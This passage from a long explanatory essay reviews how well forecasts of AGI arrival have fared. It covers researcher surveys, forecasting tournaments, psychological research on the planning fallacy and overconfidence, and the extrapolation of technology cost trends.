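| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
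| Other people | 13% | 50% |
| Everyone | 36% | 22% |

Each group was small, but people who worked on AGI were twice as likely as other AI researchers to expect it in 10 to 25 years. They may have known more about it, or people who expect AGI soon may be more likely to work on it. The table doesn't show which explanation is right. The same doubt applies to the heads of today's AI companies, who give some of the earliest dates.

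Armstrong and Sotala also distinguish between "grind", meaning progress that comes reliably from more work and money, and insight. Managers can often estimate how long grind will take. But nobody knows how to predict when the Riemann hypothesis, an unsolved problem in mathematics, will be proved, and AI could be even harder to predict because people don't know which insights are missing. Many forecasters in the collection assumed that AI would arrive once computers reached a certain speed, often without showing that speed was all it needed.

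Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports on a poll of 103 AI researchers that the news site Cybernews ran in October 2026. About 52% thought that AGI required a fundamental breakthrough, yet 66% thought that AGI already existed or would arrive within five years. If everyone answered both questions, at least 19 people must have held both views, meaning that they expected the breakthrough within five years or thought it had already happened.

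### The AI Impacts surveys

Published predictions come from people who chose to make them, whereas a survey can put the same question to everyone in a defined group. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has run the largest series of surveys, questioning researchers who had recently published at leading AI conferences. Its main question is when machines, without human help, will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. It also asks, in another version, when machines will be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply. Both questions are about what is feasible, regardless of adoption.

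*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, gives the dates of the first three survey rounds. AI Impacts published the fourth in September 2026, and *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian financial news site Portfolio, reports its results.

| Survey taken | Response rate | Even odds for every task | Even odds for every occupation |
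|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 21% | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 17% | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 15% | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 10% | 2042 | 2098 |

The forecast date for AI being able to do every task hardly changed between 2016 and 2022. It then moved 13 years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, a period that included the launch of ChatGPT, and another five years earlier by the end of 2024. According to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), the 2023 questions were nearly identical to the earlier ones. Researchers from the four publication venues added that year also gave similar answers to those from the original two, so the shift probably reflects a real change of opinion.

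The expected wait in these answers fell from 45 years in 2016 to 18 in 2024. This doesn't fit the joke that AI is always twenty years away, which implies a constant wait. The latest answer is inside Armstrong and Sotala's cluster, though, so the joke will start to fit if the wait stays at about 18 years in future surveys.

The falling response rate makes it harder to know whom the surveys represent. For the latest round, AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 email addresses, received 2,052 responses and analysed 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake. In 2023, Grace and colleagues found that most of the groups they compared responded at similar rates, but people with strong views on AGI may still have been more willing to answer. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the conferences from which AI Impacts draws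 its sample. The answers were about 21 months old when they were published, so they don't reflect anything that happened in 2025 or 2026.

### How the question changes the answer

Respondents in 2023 expected machines to be able to do every occupation 69 years after they could do every task better and more cheaply than people, and respondents in 2024 put the gap at 56 years. This is the strangest result, because occupations are made up of tasks, and a machine that can do every task should be able to do every occupation too.

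Grace and colleagues don't know why. They point out that only the question about tasks includes the assumption that science will continue without major disruption. Before the question about occupations, respondents also had to consider surgeons, truck drivers and two other jobs, and then name an occupation they expected to be among the last automated. Thinking of a hard case may have made full automation seem further away. If so, people who answered only the question about tasks may have given dates that were too early because they hadn't thought of one. The list of jobs may also have made people think about adoption, despite the instruction to ignore it.

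The format of the question also affects the forecasts. In 2023, half the respondents gave the years by which they thought the chance of a milestone would reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half gave the chance of reaching it within fixed periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. For machines that can do every task, even odds were 17 years away under the first format and 34 years away under the second. That 17-year difference is larger than the 13-year shift between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. It doesn't explain the shift, because AI Impacts used both formats each time, but it makes the year 2047 look much less precise. Sarma and colleagues estimate that such framing usually shifts forecasts by 10 to 15 years.

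To combine the answers in 2023, AI Impacts' analysts fitted a smooth curve to each person's three answers, averaged the curves and found the year in which the average reached 50%. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, notes that both the fitting and the averaging require judgement. For example, a researcher might give chances of 5%, 15% and 40% for 10, 20 and 50 years. She never gave a year for a 50% chance, so the analysts have to extrapolate one from her fitted curve, more than 50 years ahead.

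Grace and colleagues also estimated timelines indirectly, by asking researchers how far their own field had come towards human-level performance since they joined it and projecting the same rate forward. The median projection was 19 years, close to the 24 years from the direct question. But this method assumes that researchers can tell how much progress is still needed, which is also in dispute.

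The 2016 survey's forecasts for 32 specific AI milestones are now old enough to check. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* compared the median dates with what had happened by the time ChatGPT appeared. It judged the overall pace "just right", but warned that deciding whether AI had reached a milestone was hard and subjective. This is good evidence that AI researchers can judge the speed of progress on particular tasks several years ahead, but weaker evidence that their dates for machines that can do everything are accurate.

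### Too early

In November 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, told a conference in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now". He thought deep learning would obviously do better than radiologists within five years, though he added that it might take ten. Hospitals started using AI to help read scans, but they kept hiring radiologists. *The New York Times* reported in May 2025 that the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, had more than 400 radiologists, 55% more than in 2016. Hinton told the newspaper that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only image analysis, and that he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

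Even if Hinton had been right about images, his advice would have been sound only if hospitals wanted fewer radiologists once machines could read scans well. Radiologists also advise other doctors, perform procedures and take responsibility for diagnoses. The survey respondents who expected machines to take over occupations decades after tasks may have had such difficulties in mind.

In March 2025 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, said that AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months and might be writing essentially all of it in twelve. He did not say whose code he meant. Anthropic is a favourable place to test the forecast, since its programmers had early access to its models and good reason to use them. In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), the company reported that its model Claude had written over 80% of the code merged there in May 2026. The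 share was apparently still below 90% eight months after the end of Amodei's three-to-six-month window.

Amodei had said in October 2025 that the 90% forecast was already true within Anthropic. The two claims are hard to reconcile unless they measure different things, such as all generated code and the code finally accepted. Both also come from Anthropic. Still, the company reports that Claude's share was in the low single digits before February 2025. Amodei's forecast was therefore too early, but expecting AI to write only a small part of Anthropic's code in 2026 would have been a bigger mistake.

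The scenario *AI 2027* also predicted faster progress than occurred. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and four co-authors published it in April 2025. It describes month by month how AI might develop, with a superhuman AI programmer arriving in March 2027. They later graded its forecasts for 2025 and estimated that the quantities they could measure had advanced at about 65% of the predicted pace, while most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule. One of the clearest misses was on SWE-bench Verified, a test in which AI systems fix real software bugs. The scenario predicted a top score of 85% by mid-2025, but the best published scores that summer were about 75%.

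If the whole scenario ran at 65% of its intended speed, the superhuman programmer would arrive in about March 2028, a year late. This is a rough correction, because much of the scenario depends on AI speeding up AI research, and a small early delay could shrink or grow later. The forecasters were also grading their own work. But they had given enough detail for readers to see within a year where they were wrong, which few of the forecasters in Armstrong and Sotala's collection had done.

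### Too late

Other forecasters underestimated AI over the same period. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on risks to humanity for experts and "superforecasters", people with outstanding records on short-range questions, mostly about politics and economics. It asked them when an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. The superforecasters' median answer was 2035, and they gave a 2.3% chance that it would happen by the end of 2025. The experts' median answer was 2030, and they gave an 8.6% chance.

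In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind both announced systems that had reached the gold-medal score. When the Institute graded the tournament, it found that forecasters had also underestimated progress on three tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading. Across all four questions, the superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to what happened, and the experts 24.6%. Language models improved faster than either group expected, and that one mistake affected all four answers. Even so, people with excellent forecasting records on other subjects greatly underestimated the speed of AI progress.

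The Institute now runs a standing panel, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). In 2026, the Institute said recent test results suggested that the panel's median expert was still substantially underestimating progress. According to Portfolio, the median expert expects much less progress than the heads of leading AI companies do, and the public expects less than the experts in 71% of the forecasts. For example, the experts think AI will assist with 18% of American working hours by 2030, while the public's median answer is 10%.

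In the summer of 2025, forecasts about AI proved wrong in both directions. AI reached the Olympiad gold-medal score ten years before the superforecasters' median date, while the best systems were about ten points short of the coding score in *AI 2027*. Each error was in line with the forecast's general outlook, since the superforecasters had expected slow progress and *AI 2027* had predicted very fast progress.

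The results were more even in a broader survey, in which a large group of people recorded forecasts early in 2025 for the end of that year. *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, by the AI Futures Project, the organisation behind *AI 2027*, reports that the median forecasts were about right on benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare AI systems. They were too low on AI companies' revenue growth and too high on how much attention the public would pay to AI. These results don't fit a general rule that forecasters underestimate test scores and overestimate effects on the economy.

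### Whether test scores settle the date

The median respondent to the 2025 survey expected machines to be better than humans at every cognitive task by 2030. Respondents had been about right on benchmarks, but that is weak evidence for the 2030 date. *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, by the research group Epoch AI, found that respondents who expected such machines after 2030 predicted 2025 about as well as those who expected them by then. Those with later dates did slightly better, but the difference was small enough to be chance.

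A correct prediction supports one view over another only if the two views predicted different things. Epoch mentions Eli Lifland, a co-author of *AI 2027* whose median date was at one point about 2031, and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the company Mechanize, who has argued that AGI is several decades away. People with such different dates can still expect similar benchmark scores next year. They disagree about what those scores imply, including how much AI systems with high scores speed up AI research and how much of a real job the tests leave out. Some researchers, such as the group METR, try to get closer to real work by measuring how long a task AI can complete.

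The AI Impacts surveys show a similar separation. In 2023, researchers gave 33 of 39 specific tasks at least an even chance of being feasible for AI within ten years. These included building a payment website from scratch and writing a song that listeners could not tell from a real one by a famous artist. The harder tasks included wiring a house and solving one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics. The researchers gave even odds that AI would be able to do every task within 24 years, so they evidently thought that much would remain after it could do most of the list.

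Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the average date for the 32 tasks that appeared in both moved only one year earlier, while the date for machines that can do everything moved 13 years earlier. Researchers may have had a good reason for this, because ChatGPT was a single system that could do many different things, which is evidence about generality that a list of separate tasks would miss. Or they may have responded to the excitement of that year, and the survey answers alone can't show which explanation is right.

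Test scores are still relevant to AGI forecasts. If AI systems had stopped improving on tests in 2023, people expecting AGI by 2030 would have had to choose later dates. Rapid improvement keeps the early dates possible but doesn't show that they are right. A better way to decide between Lifland's view and Erdil's would be to measure something on which their predictions differ, such as how much AI research speeds up once AI systems write most of the code, or how many jobs companies can fully automate after test scores reach their maximum.

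### The dates still open

The long-range forecasts quoted in 2026 differ by about two decades, partly because they refer to different events. The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveyed its panel in April and May 2026, counts a system as AGI only if it outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree that AGI existed before 2100. Assuming that happens, the experts' median year was 2050 and the superforecasters' was 2047.

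People who quote 2050 as the panel's date leave out the 20% chance that AGI does not arrive this century. If AGI has an 80% chance of arriving this century and half of that chance falls before 2050, the chance of AGI by 2050 is about 40%, and the year with even odds is later. This calculation is approximate because it combines the typical answers to two questions, which may not come from the same person.

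The Institute often asks its experts to predict what the panel will say, which is easy to confuse with predicting the event itself. It corrected its wording on one result in response to discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum under *Introducing LEAP*, the post that announced the panel. The average expert had predicted that 23% of panellists would say in 2030 that AI most closely matched a scenario of rapid progress, but the Institute's report had presented this as a 23% probability of the scenario. An expert might answer 23% because they are certain that the evidence in 2030 will be mixed and that 23% of the panel will read it as rapid progress, or because they think there is a 23% chance of progress so obvious that everyone agrees.

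Metaculus, the forecasting website, has two well-known questions with less demanding targets. At the end of July 2026, its users' median date for "weakly general" AI was August 2028. To qualify, a system has to pass several set tests, including a conversation test and an old video game. Their median date for the first general AI system, which also has to pass a longer conversation test and do some physical work, such as assembling a complicated model car from its instructions, was October 2032. Sarma and colleagues report that forecasts for such milestones, even those that involve robotics, have shortened from about 50 years to about five.

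These dates are earlier than the latest AI Impacts survey's date of 2042, but a system could assemble the model car and pass the tests without being able to do every task more cheaply than a person. Metaculus users, like the people in the 2025 survey, also choose to take part, and people who follow AI closely enough to do so may expect such systems sooner than others do.

Deciding whether these forecasts came true may also be difficult. In the Cybernews poll, 22% of the researchers said AGI already existed. The poll defined AGI as a system that performs a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks outside its original training. Researchers who agree about what current systems can do may still disagree about how wide that range has to be. The detailed tests on Metaculus avoid most of that disagreement.

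## Psychological studies of how people predict

Records of old forecasts show how often people were wrong, but rarely why. Psychologists can study the causes more directly because they choose the questions, ask for probabilities and change one condition at a time. Most of their studies concern familiar tasks, facts people could look up, or events in politics and the economy, so the results may not all apply to forecasts about inventions.

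### Plans that run late

In 1979, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky named the planning fallacy, which is the belief that one's own project will go to plan despite knowing that most similar projects have run late. *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (Buehler, Griffin and Ross, 1994) studied it in 37 psychology students who were finishing their honours theses at the University of Waterloo in Canada. An interviewer phoned each student and asked for a best estimate of the submission date, as well as the dates they would expect if everything went as well as possible and as badly as possible.

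| Prediction | Predicted days (average) | Actual days (average) | Students who finished in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything goes well | 27.4 | 55.5 | 10.8% |
| Best estimate | 33.9 | 55.5 | 29.7% |
| Everything goes badly | 48.6 | 55.5 | 48.7% |

Fewer than half the students met even their worst-case date. The averages leave out four students who had still not submitted two semesters later, so the true average delay was longer. The predictions were still informative, because students who named later dates generally finished later (the correlation was 0.77).

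In a second study, Buehler and colleagues asked students how sure they were of finishing various tasks by the dates they had given. For academic projects, their average confidence was 74%, but they finished only 37% by those dates. They were also too confident about chores such as fixing a bicycle. *Backward planning*, a later paper, cites similar findings for many kinds of personal, academic and paid work.

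To find out why, Buehler and colleagues recorded another group thinking aloud while they predicted. On average, 71% of a student's thoughts were about how the work would go, 3% were about problems that might come up, and 7% were about past projects. In another experiment, the researchers told some students to connect their past experience with their prediction, and these students showed no optimistic bias. People who predicted when somebody else would finish overestimated how long the work would take.

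### Correcting an estimate

Kahneman later turned the lesson into a method called reference-class forecasting. *Planning for the planning fallacy*, an article from the Project Management Institute, describes the version that he and Dan Lovallo published in 2003. The forecaster collects similar projects, finds the distribution of their costs or completion times, and compares the new project with them. Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large construction projects, simplified the method by comparing predicted with actual costs in a large sample and using the typical overrun to correct new estimates.

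In the thesis data, the students took 55.5 days on average, 1.64 times the 33.9 days they had predicted. Applying this correction, a student in the next year's class who expects to need 30 days should plan for about 49. If she only wants even odds of finishing in time, about 43 days might be enough, since about half the students met their worst-case dates, which were on average 1.43 times as far away as their best estimates.

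Correcting a forecast against past results requires finished projects of the same kind. *Planning Fallacy*, an essay by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, recommends this method for a task "broadly similar" to earlier ones. AGI has no such predecessors, so any correction would depend on a disputed choice of reference class.

### Ranges that are too narrow

In the usual experiment on ranges, researchers ask questions with numerical answers, such as the length of the Nile, and people give a low and a high figure that they are 90% sure the answer lies between. If people were well calibrated, 90% of their ranges would contain the answer. *The Trouble with Overconfidence* (Moore and Healy, 2008) reports that fewer than half of the ranges contain it, and *Overconfidence in interval estimates* (McKenzie, Liersch and Yaniv, 2008) puts the typical figure at about 50%.

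McKenzie and colleagues asked information-technology professionals and students to give ranges as answers to questions about the industry and about the students' university. The experts' ranges were centred closer to the truth but were also narrower, so the two groups were about equally overconfident.

Some of this overconfidence comes from how researchers ask the question. People are much less overconfident when they choose between two possible answers than when they give a range. In an example from a post co-written by the philosopher Matthew Mandelkern, people's 80% ranges contained the truth 39% of the time when they stated the whole range at once, and 57% of the time when they gave the low and high ends as separate judgements. Asking for the ends separately reduced the overconfidence by about half.

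In *Overconfidence in interval estimates* (2004), Soll and Klayman found that people's ranges were sometimes only 40% as wide as they needed to be. Someone that overconfident who gave 2045 to 2065 as her 90% range for AGI would need a range of 50 years instead of 20, such as 2030 to 2080. Someone who said 2028 to 2032 would need about ten years instead of four, and most of the extra years would have to come after 2032, because AGI can't arrive in a year that has already passed. Widening the range therefore makes AGI soon more likely on the first forecast and less likely on the second.

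Professional economists are overconfident too, although they get regular feedback. The Irish Times (2024) reported on a study of 16,559 forecasts made since 1968 for the American Survey of Professional Forecasters. On average, the economists were 53% confident and right 23% of the time. Even when they were completely certain, they were right only about two-thirds of the time.

The length of the forecast also matters. Axios' *Forecasters get more overconfident the further into the future they look* (2024) describes an analysis by Marco Del Negro, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, of the same survey from 1982 to 2022. According to the New York Fed (2024), the economists' stated uncertainty roughly matched the size of their errors for forecasts of up to a year, but not for longer ones. AGI forecasters usually look much further ahead and have had no feedback on the main question.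 They may well be more overconfident than the economists, but the size of the difference can't be estimated from these data.

### Stories that sound likely

Two events together can never be more probable than either one alone. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), Tversky and Kahneman called violations of this rule the conjunction fallacy and tested for it in 115 people, most of them professional analysts, at a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other estimated the probability that, in that year, the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two powers would completely suspend relations.

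The geometric mean of the estimates was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the invasion and suspension together. The more detailed event had to be less likely, yet the forecasters who read about it gave it more than three times the probability. Students made the same mistake about a flood that would drown more than 1,000 people. They gave a 2.2% probability to such a flood anywhere in North America and 3.1% to one caused by an earthquake in California.

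No single forecaster contradicted himself, because each saw only one version. Those who read about Poland may have learned of a danger that the others had not considered. In that case, the others' estimate was too low because they had failed to imagine that danger. Under either explanation, a plausible story can raise people's estimate of a probability without adding evidence about the world.

Detailed accounts of how AI will develop, such as *AI 2027*, can seem more likely than they are. A forecast with five steps, each 80% likely if the earlier ones happen, has only a 33% chance of coming true in full, although every step sounds probable. In *Burdensome Details*, Yudkowsky warns that futurists can use such stories to make a large package of weak claims persuasive. A scenario may leave readers too confident in the whole sequence even if its writers know it is unlikely.

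Tversky and Kahneman also note that when people think in scenarios, an outcome that needs a series of likely steps seems more probable than an equally probable outcome that can come about in many unlikely ways. Their example is the success of a careful plan compared with its failure. This helps to explain forecasts that are too early, because a planner imagines one path to success and overlooks the many ways to fail. It could also explain some that are too late, because a sceptic may find each route to a technology unpromising without calculating the chance that at least one works. If there are three independent routes, each with a 30% chance, that combined chance is 66%.

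### Twenty-five years ahead

Very few studies have collected explicit probabilities and then waited decades to score them. *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) scored judgements from 1988 and 1997 that looked 5, 10 and 25 years ahead. The 13 forecasters in 1988 and 34 in 1997 estimated the chance that particular countries would declare themselves nuclear powers, backed by a test explosion. Those in 1997 also estimated the chance of particular borders changing. Tetlock and colleagues used the Brier score, on which lower is better, to compare specialists in each subject with well-educated generalists.

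| Years ahead | Nuclear weapons, specialists | Nuclear weapons, generalists | Borders, specialists | Borders, generalists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| 10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| 25 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

The specialists made more accurate forecasts about nuclear weapons than the generalists, however far ahead they were forecasting. In 25-year forecasts, they gave an average probability of 72% to the events that happened and 9% to those that did not, while the generalists gave 52% and 13%. Specialists did no better than generalists on borders. Both groups became less accurate on both subjects as they forecast further ahead, but errors about borders grew about 2.5 times as fast as errors about nuclear weapons.

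The scores worsen partly because more countries change over 25 years than over five. Someone who had ruled out every new nuclear power would have scored 0.02 over five years, as good as the specialists, but 0.12 over 25. In *Exploring the limits on Meliorism* (2024), a reply to commentators, Tetlock and colleagues measured how well forecasters separated the countries that changed from those that did not, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. On nuclear weapons, the specialists' score barely fell, from 0.98 at five years to 0.97 at 25, while the generalists' score fell from 0.93 to 0.89.

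The forecasters also tended to underestimate how chances add up over time. A 10% chance in every five-year period amounts to a 41% chance over 25 years, since 1 − 0.9⁵ = 0.41. Most people who gave at least 10% for the first five years raised their later estimates by less than this formula implies. They may have stayed too close to their first number, or they may have expected the chance per period to fall. An AGI sceptic who gives 10% by 2031 and 15% by 2051 must expect such a fall, because those estimates imply only about a 6% chance over the following twenty years if AGI hasn't arrived by 2031.

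These results show that some people can make useful forecasts 25 years ahead, but only under favourable conditions. Tetlock and colleagues deliberately chose subjects that change slowly, and many of the questions were easy, such as whether Sweden would build a nuclear bomb. Only India, Pakistan and North Korea became declared nuclear powers, so the specialists' success depends on a few events.

### What forecasters stand to gain

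Sociologists who study technological expectations also explain bold forecasts by their usefulness to the people who make them. A founder who says a machine is five years away can attract investors and staff before she has a product, and her rivals then have a reason to promise something similar. Critics can benefit too. A warning about a machine that will soon transform society draws more attention than a warning about one that may disappoint, so a critic may repeat a company's forecast and change only its tone.

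It is harder to show that incentives distort forecasts. Planners expected the Sydney Opera House to open in 1963 and cost $7 million. It opened in 1973, smaller than planned, and cost $102 million. Buehler and colleagues suggest that supporters of large public projects may give low estimates on purpose to win approval. But we can't tell from an overrun alone whether the planners were dishonest or mistaken, and the thesis students also finished later than they predicted, even though they had no one to win over.

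Buehler and colleagues also tested whether people give early dates to look good. They told half the students in their second study that they would check the accuracy of the predictions, and these students were just as optimistic as the others. Some second-hand evidence points the other way. A comment under Yudkowsky's *Planning Fallacy* quotes Wikipedia's account of an experiment in which people who predicted anonymously showed no optimistic bias.

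Tetlock and colleagues found that nuclear specialists overestimated the spread of nuclear weapons by about one percentage point on average, and generalists by three. The researchers had expected specialists to exaggerate the dangers they study, because alarm makes their work seem more important. But they had promised the forecasters anonymity, and with no public to impress, the specialists may have been more restrained than they would have been on television. A better test would compare the same people's public and anonymous forecasts. Comparing the heads of AI companies with anonymous survey respondents would not be enough, because the two groups differ in more than their incentives.

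### Whether the findings apply to inventions

The planning fallacy is the hardest of these findings to apply to AGI. The students knew what a thesis was and roughly what work remained, whereas nobody has a complete list of the steps to AGI. That could make delays worse, because planners cannot allow time for problems they haven't noticed. But the remaining problems can also turn out to be easier than they look, as Wilbur Wright's did after 1901.

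If the planning fallacy carried over to technology forecasts, people building a technology would predict it too early and outside observers would predict it too late. Herbert Simon's forecasts and the superforecasters' 2035 date for a mathematics gold medal fit this pattern, but Wright's forecast doesn't, because he was building the machine himself and still expected to wait decades. Many AGI forecasters also aren't planning anything, only extending a trend or answering a survey. Multiplying a founder's five-year forecast by 1.64 to get eight years would therefore have no basis.

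The tendency to give ranges that are too narrow is more likely to apply to AGI forecasts, because it appears in general-knowledge questions, in experts' own fields and in economic forecasts, none of which requires the forecaster to know a series of steps. This is a reason to widen the range of an AGI forecast, but it doesn't show whether the central date is too early or too late.

Tetlock and colleagues use what one commentator, Treisman, called causal regularity to explain why specialists had an advantage in forecasting the spread of nuclear weapons but not border changes. Building a bomb depends on well-understood engineering and a few political conditions, while borders change for many local reasons. The nuclear specialists were forecasting which countries would repeat something others had already done. AGI would be the first of its kind, so it looks more like the border questions. Some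 parts of AI may be more regular, however, since the researchers surveyed in 2016 were about right on the overall pace of progress on particular tasks.

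## Extrapolating a measured trend

Technologies change most regularly in quantities engineers can measure, such as the price of a solar panel or the number of transistors on a chip. A forecaster can plot one of these quantities over time and extend the line. In the collections of old forecasts, quantitative forecasts and forecasts about computing did better than most. Anyone can also test the method without waiting decades, by extending the earlier part of a data series and comparing the result with the later part.

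### Moore's law and Wright's law

Gordon Moore, a co-founder of the chipmaker Intel, predicted that the number of transistors on an integrated circuit would double every two years. Researchers now use "Moore's law" more broadly, for any technology whose cost falls by a constant percentage each year:

p = p₀e^(μt)

where p₀ is the cost at the start, t is the time in years and μ is the yearly rate of change, which is negative when the cost is falling. If μ is −0.10, the cost halves about every seven years.

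Theodore Wright, who studied aircraft production, proposed in 1936 that cost depends on experience instead of time:

p = p₁x^(−w)

Here x is the number of units ever made, p₁ is the cost of the first one and w measures how fast the makers learn. If w is 0.32, the cost falls by about 20% every time total production doubles.

Under Moore's law a buyer only has to wait for a lower price, but under Wright's law the price falls only if somebody keeps making the product. The two laws are hard to tell apart in practice because total production usually grows exponentially. If it grows at a rate g, Wright's law implies that the cost falls at a steady rate of w times g per year, the same pattern as under Moore's law.

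### Testing the laws on the past

*Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) tested six laws of this kind on 62 technologies, including transistors, industrial chemicals and beer, with 10 to 39 years of data for each. The researchers fitted each law only to the data before a chosen past year, then forecast the years that followed, a method called hindcasting. Wright's law gave the best forecasts, with Moore's close behind. A formula combining these two laws fitted past data well, but its extra parameters let it fit the noise as well as the trend, and it forecast so badly that the researchers dropped it from the comparison.

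Forecast errors varied about ten times as much between technologies as between laws. Checking one law against the other doesn't help much. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) reports that Wright's law only slightly outperforms Moore's, and that the two usually miss in the same direction by a similar amount.

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how wrong such forecasts should be. They assumed that each year's cost changes by an average rate plus a random shock, and that the shocks last. If a shortage raises the price this year, next year's price starts from the higher level. They made 6,391 hindcasts of up to 20 years for 53 technologies, usually from only five yearly changes in cost. In the simplest version of their model, the variance of the error (its average square, measured on the logarithm of the cost)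 is proportional to

τ + τ²/m

where τ is the number of years ahead and m is the number of years of data. The τ is there because shocks accumulate. The τ²/m is there because the forecaster has only estimated the slope of the trend, and an error in the slope does more damage the further the line extends.

With 20 years of data, the sum is 10 + 100/20 = 15 for a forecast ten years ahead and 20 + 400/20 = 40 for one twenty years ahead. Doubling the horizon multiplies the variance by about 2.7 and the typical error by about 1.6. With only five years of data, the sum for twenty years ahead would be 100 instead of 40.

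Solar module prices have yearly shocks of about 15%. By this formula, a typical forecast from 20 years of data would be wrong by a factor of 1.8 after ten years and 2.6 after twenty. Those figures are too small because good and bad years tend to come in runs. Farmer and Lafond found that ignoring this understates the squared errors about twofold, and their corrected formula gives factors of about 2.2 and 3.6. Over twenty years, a price falling at 10% a year would drop by a factor of about seven. A forecaster could therefore be fairly sure that solar modules would get much cheaper, but could not predict their price precisely.

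These results probably make the method look more accurate than it is. Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose costs had not clearly fallen, including crude oil and nuclear electricity. They chose which to drop by looking at each complete data series, which a forecaster partway through it could not have seen. The tests are therefore better evidence of how steady lasting trends are than of how often promising trends fail.

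The errors ran in both directions. Farmer and Lafond found some evidence that progress was slower than forecast at horizons beyond 11 years. But *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024), a review of such methods, describes a 2021 test on six energy technologies in which costs fell faster than both experts and formulas had predicted.

### Infinite speed by 1982

G. Harry Stine, an American rocket engineer and science-fiction writer, extended a trend much more boldly in 1961. In *How to Think a Science Fiction Story*, he plotted the top speed of human travel. His examples included a runner at 10 mph, a horse at 30 mph, a train at 128 mph in 1905 and aircraft at 500 mph in the late 1930s. He concluded that crewed vehicles would reach "near-infinite speeds by 1982".

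Steady exponential growth never reaches infinity, and it makes a straight line on a logarithmic scale. Stine's curve bent upwards even on that scale, because speed was taking less and less time to double. If the first doubling takes 20 years, the next 10, the next 5 and so on, infinitely many doublings fit into 40 years.

According to Stine, US Air Force officers had used the curve in 1953 to predict that a vehicle would reach orbital speed late in 1957, which is when the Soviet Union launched Sputnik. Stine also expected a person to reach orbital speed in 1961, and Yuri Gagarin did so that April.

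Then the trend stopped. In 1969 the crew of Apollo 10 reached about 24,800 mph on their way back from the Moon, and no crew has gone much faster since. The speed record for jet aircraft, about 2,190 mph, dates from 1976. Concorde carried passengers at twice the speed of sound until 2003, but all of today's airliners fly slower than sound. Uncrewed probes have gone much faster than any crew by falling towards the Sun, though the fastest has not reached a thousandth of the speed of light.

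Physicists had known since 1905 that nothing could travel faster than light, so Stine could have ruled out infinite speed. Progress stopped at speeds tens of thousands of times lower because crews had reached the speed they needed for the Moon, no government paid to send them further, and too few airline passengers would pay for supersonic flight.

Stine understood that every vehicle reaches a practical limit. He thought a new kind of vehicle would always take over, as the aeroplane had from the train, but admitted he had no idea what the next one would be. Ray Kurzweil's case for lasting exponential progress similarly relies on new technologies taking over from those that reach their limits. Stine also predicted that anyone born after 2000 would live forever, barring accidents. When Damien Broderick, a writer on the technological future, asked him about such claims decades later, Stine replied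 that science fiction was still too conservative (Broderick 1996).

### Why the ceiling is hard to see

The usual model of a technology that levels off is the logistic curve, the simplest kind of S-curve:

y = L / (1 + e^(−k(t − t₀)))

where L is the ceiling, k is the early growth rate and t₀ is the time at which y reaches half the ceiling. Early on, the curve almost exactly matches an exponential. Its percentage shortfall from that exponential equals the percentage of the ceiling it has reached, so at 5% of the ceiling it is only 5% below. With yearly shocks as large as those in solar prices, nobody could see so small a gap, and the data would fit a ceiling 20 times the present level about as well as one 200 times the present level.

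A forecaster can be right that exponential growth must end and still be badly wrong about when. Theodore Modis predicted a 72% ceiling for internet adoption, which was too low, even though he had an easier problem than most forecasters because adoption cannot pass 100%. A slowdown may mean that the ceiling is close, or it may be a pause before something new, such as the smartphone, brings in more users. AI has no known maximum comparable to 100% adoption, and the date of AGI depends on whether any ceiling is above or below human ability.

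### Computers and brains

Even a perfect extrapolation predicts only the quantity being measured. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* describes a test in which Zhang and colleagues fitted Moore's law to transistor counts from 1970 to 2014, and the counts for the next four years all fell inside their predicted ranges. The forecasts did not indicate what programs would run on those transistors. To predict the date of human-level AI from a trend in computing power, a forecaster also has to estimate how much computing power a mind requires.

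In 1961 Stine wrote that the brain had about four billion circuits and that computers might match it by 1970. The roboticist Hans Moravec made a more careful estimate in 1998. He started with the retina, whose function scientists understood fairly well, and judged that a computer would need about a billion instructions per second to do its work. The brain is roughly 100,000 times larger, so he estimated that matching it would take 10¹⁴ instructions per second, and he expected cheap machines to reach that level in the 2020s. In 2005 Kurzweil raised the estimate to 10¹⁶ calculations per second. He expected $1,000 to buy that much computing power around 2020 and software to catch up by 2029.

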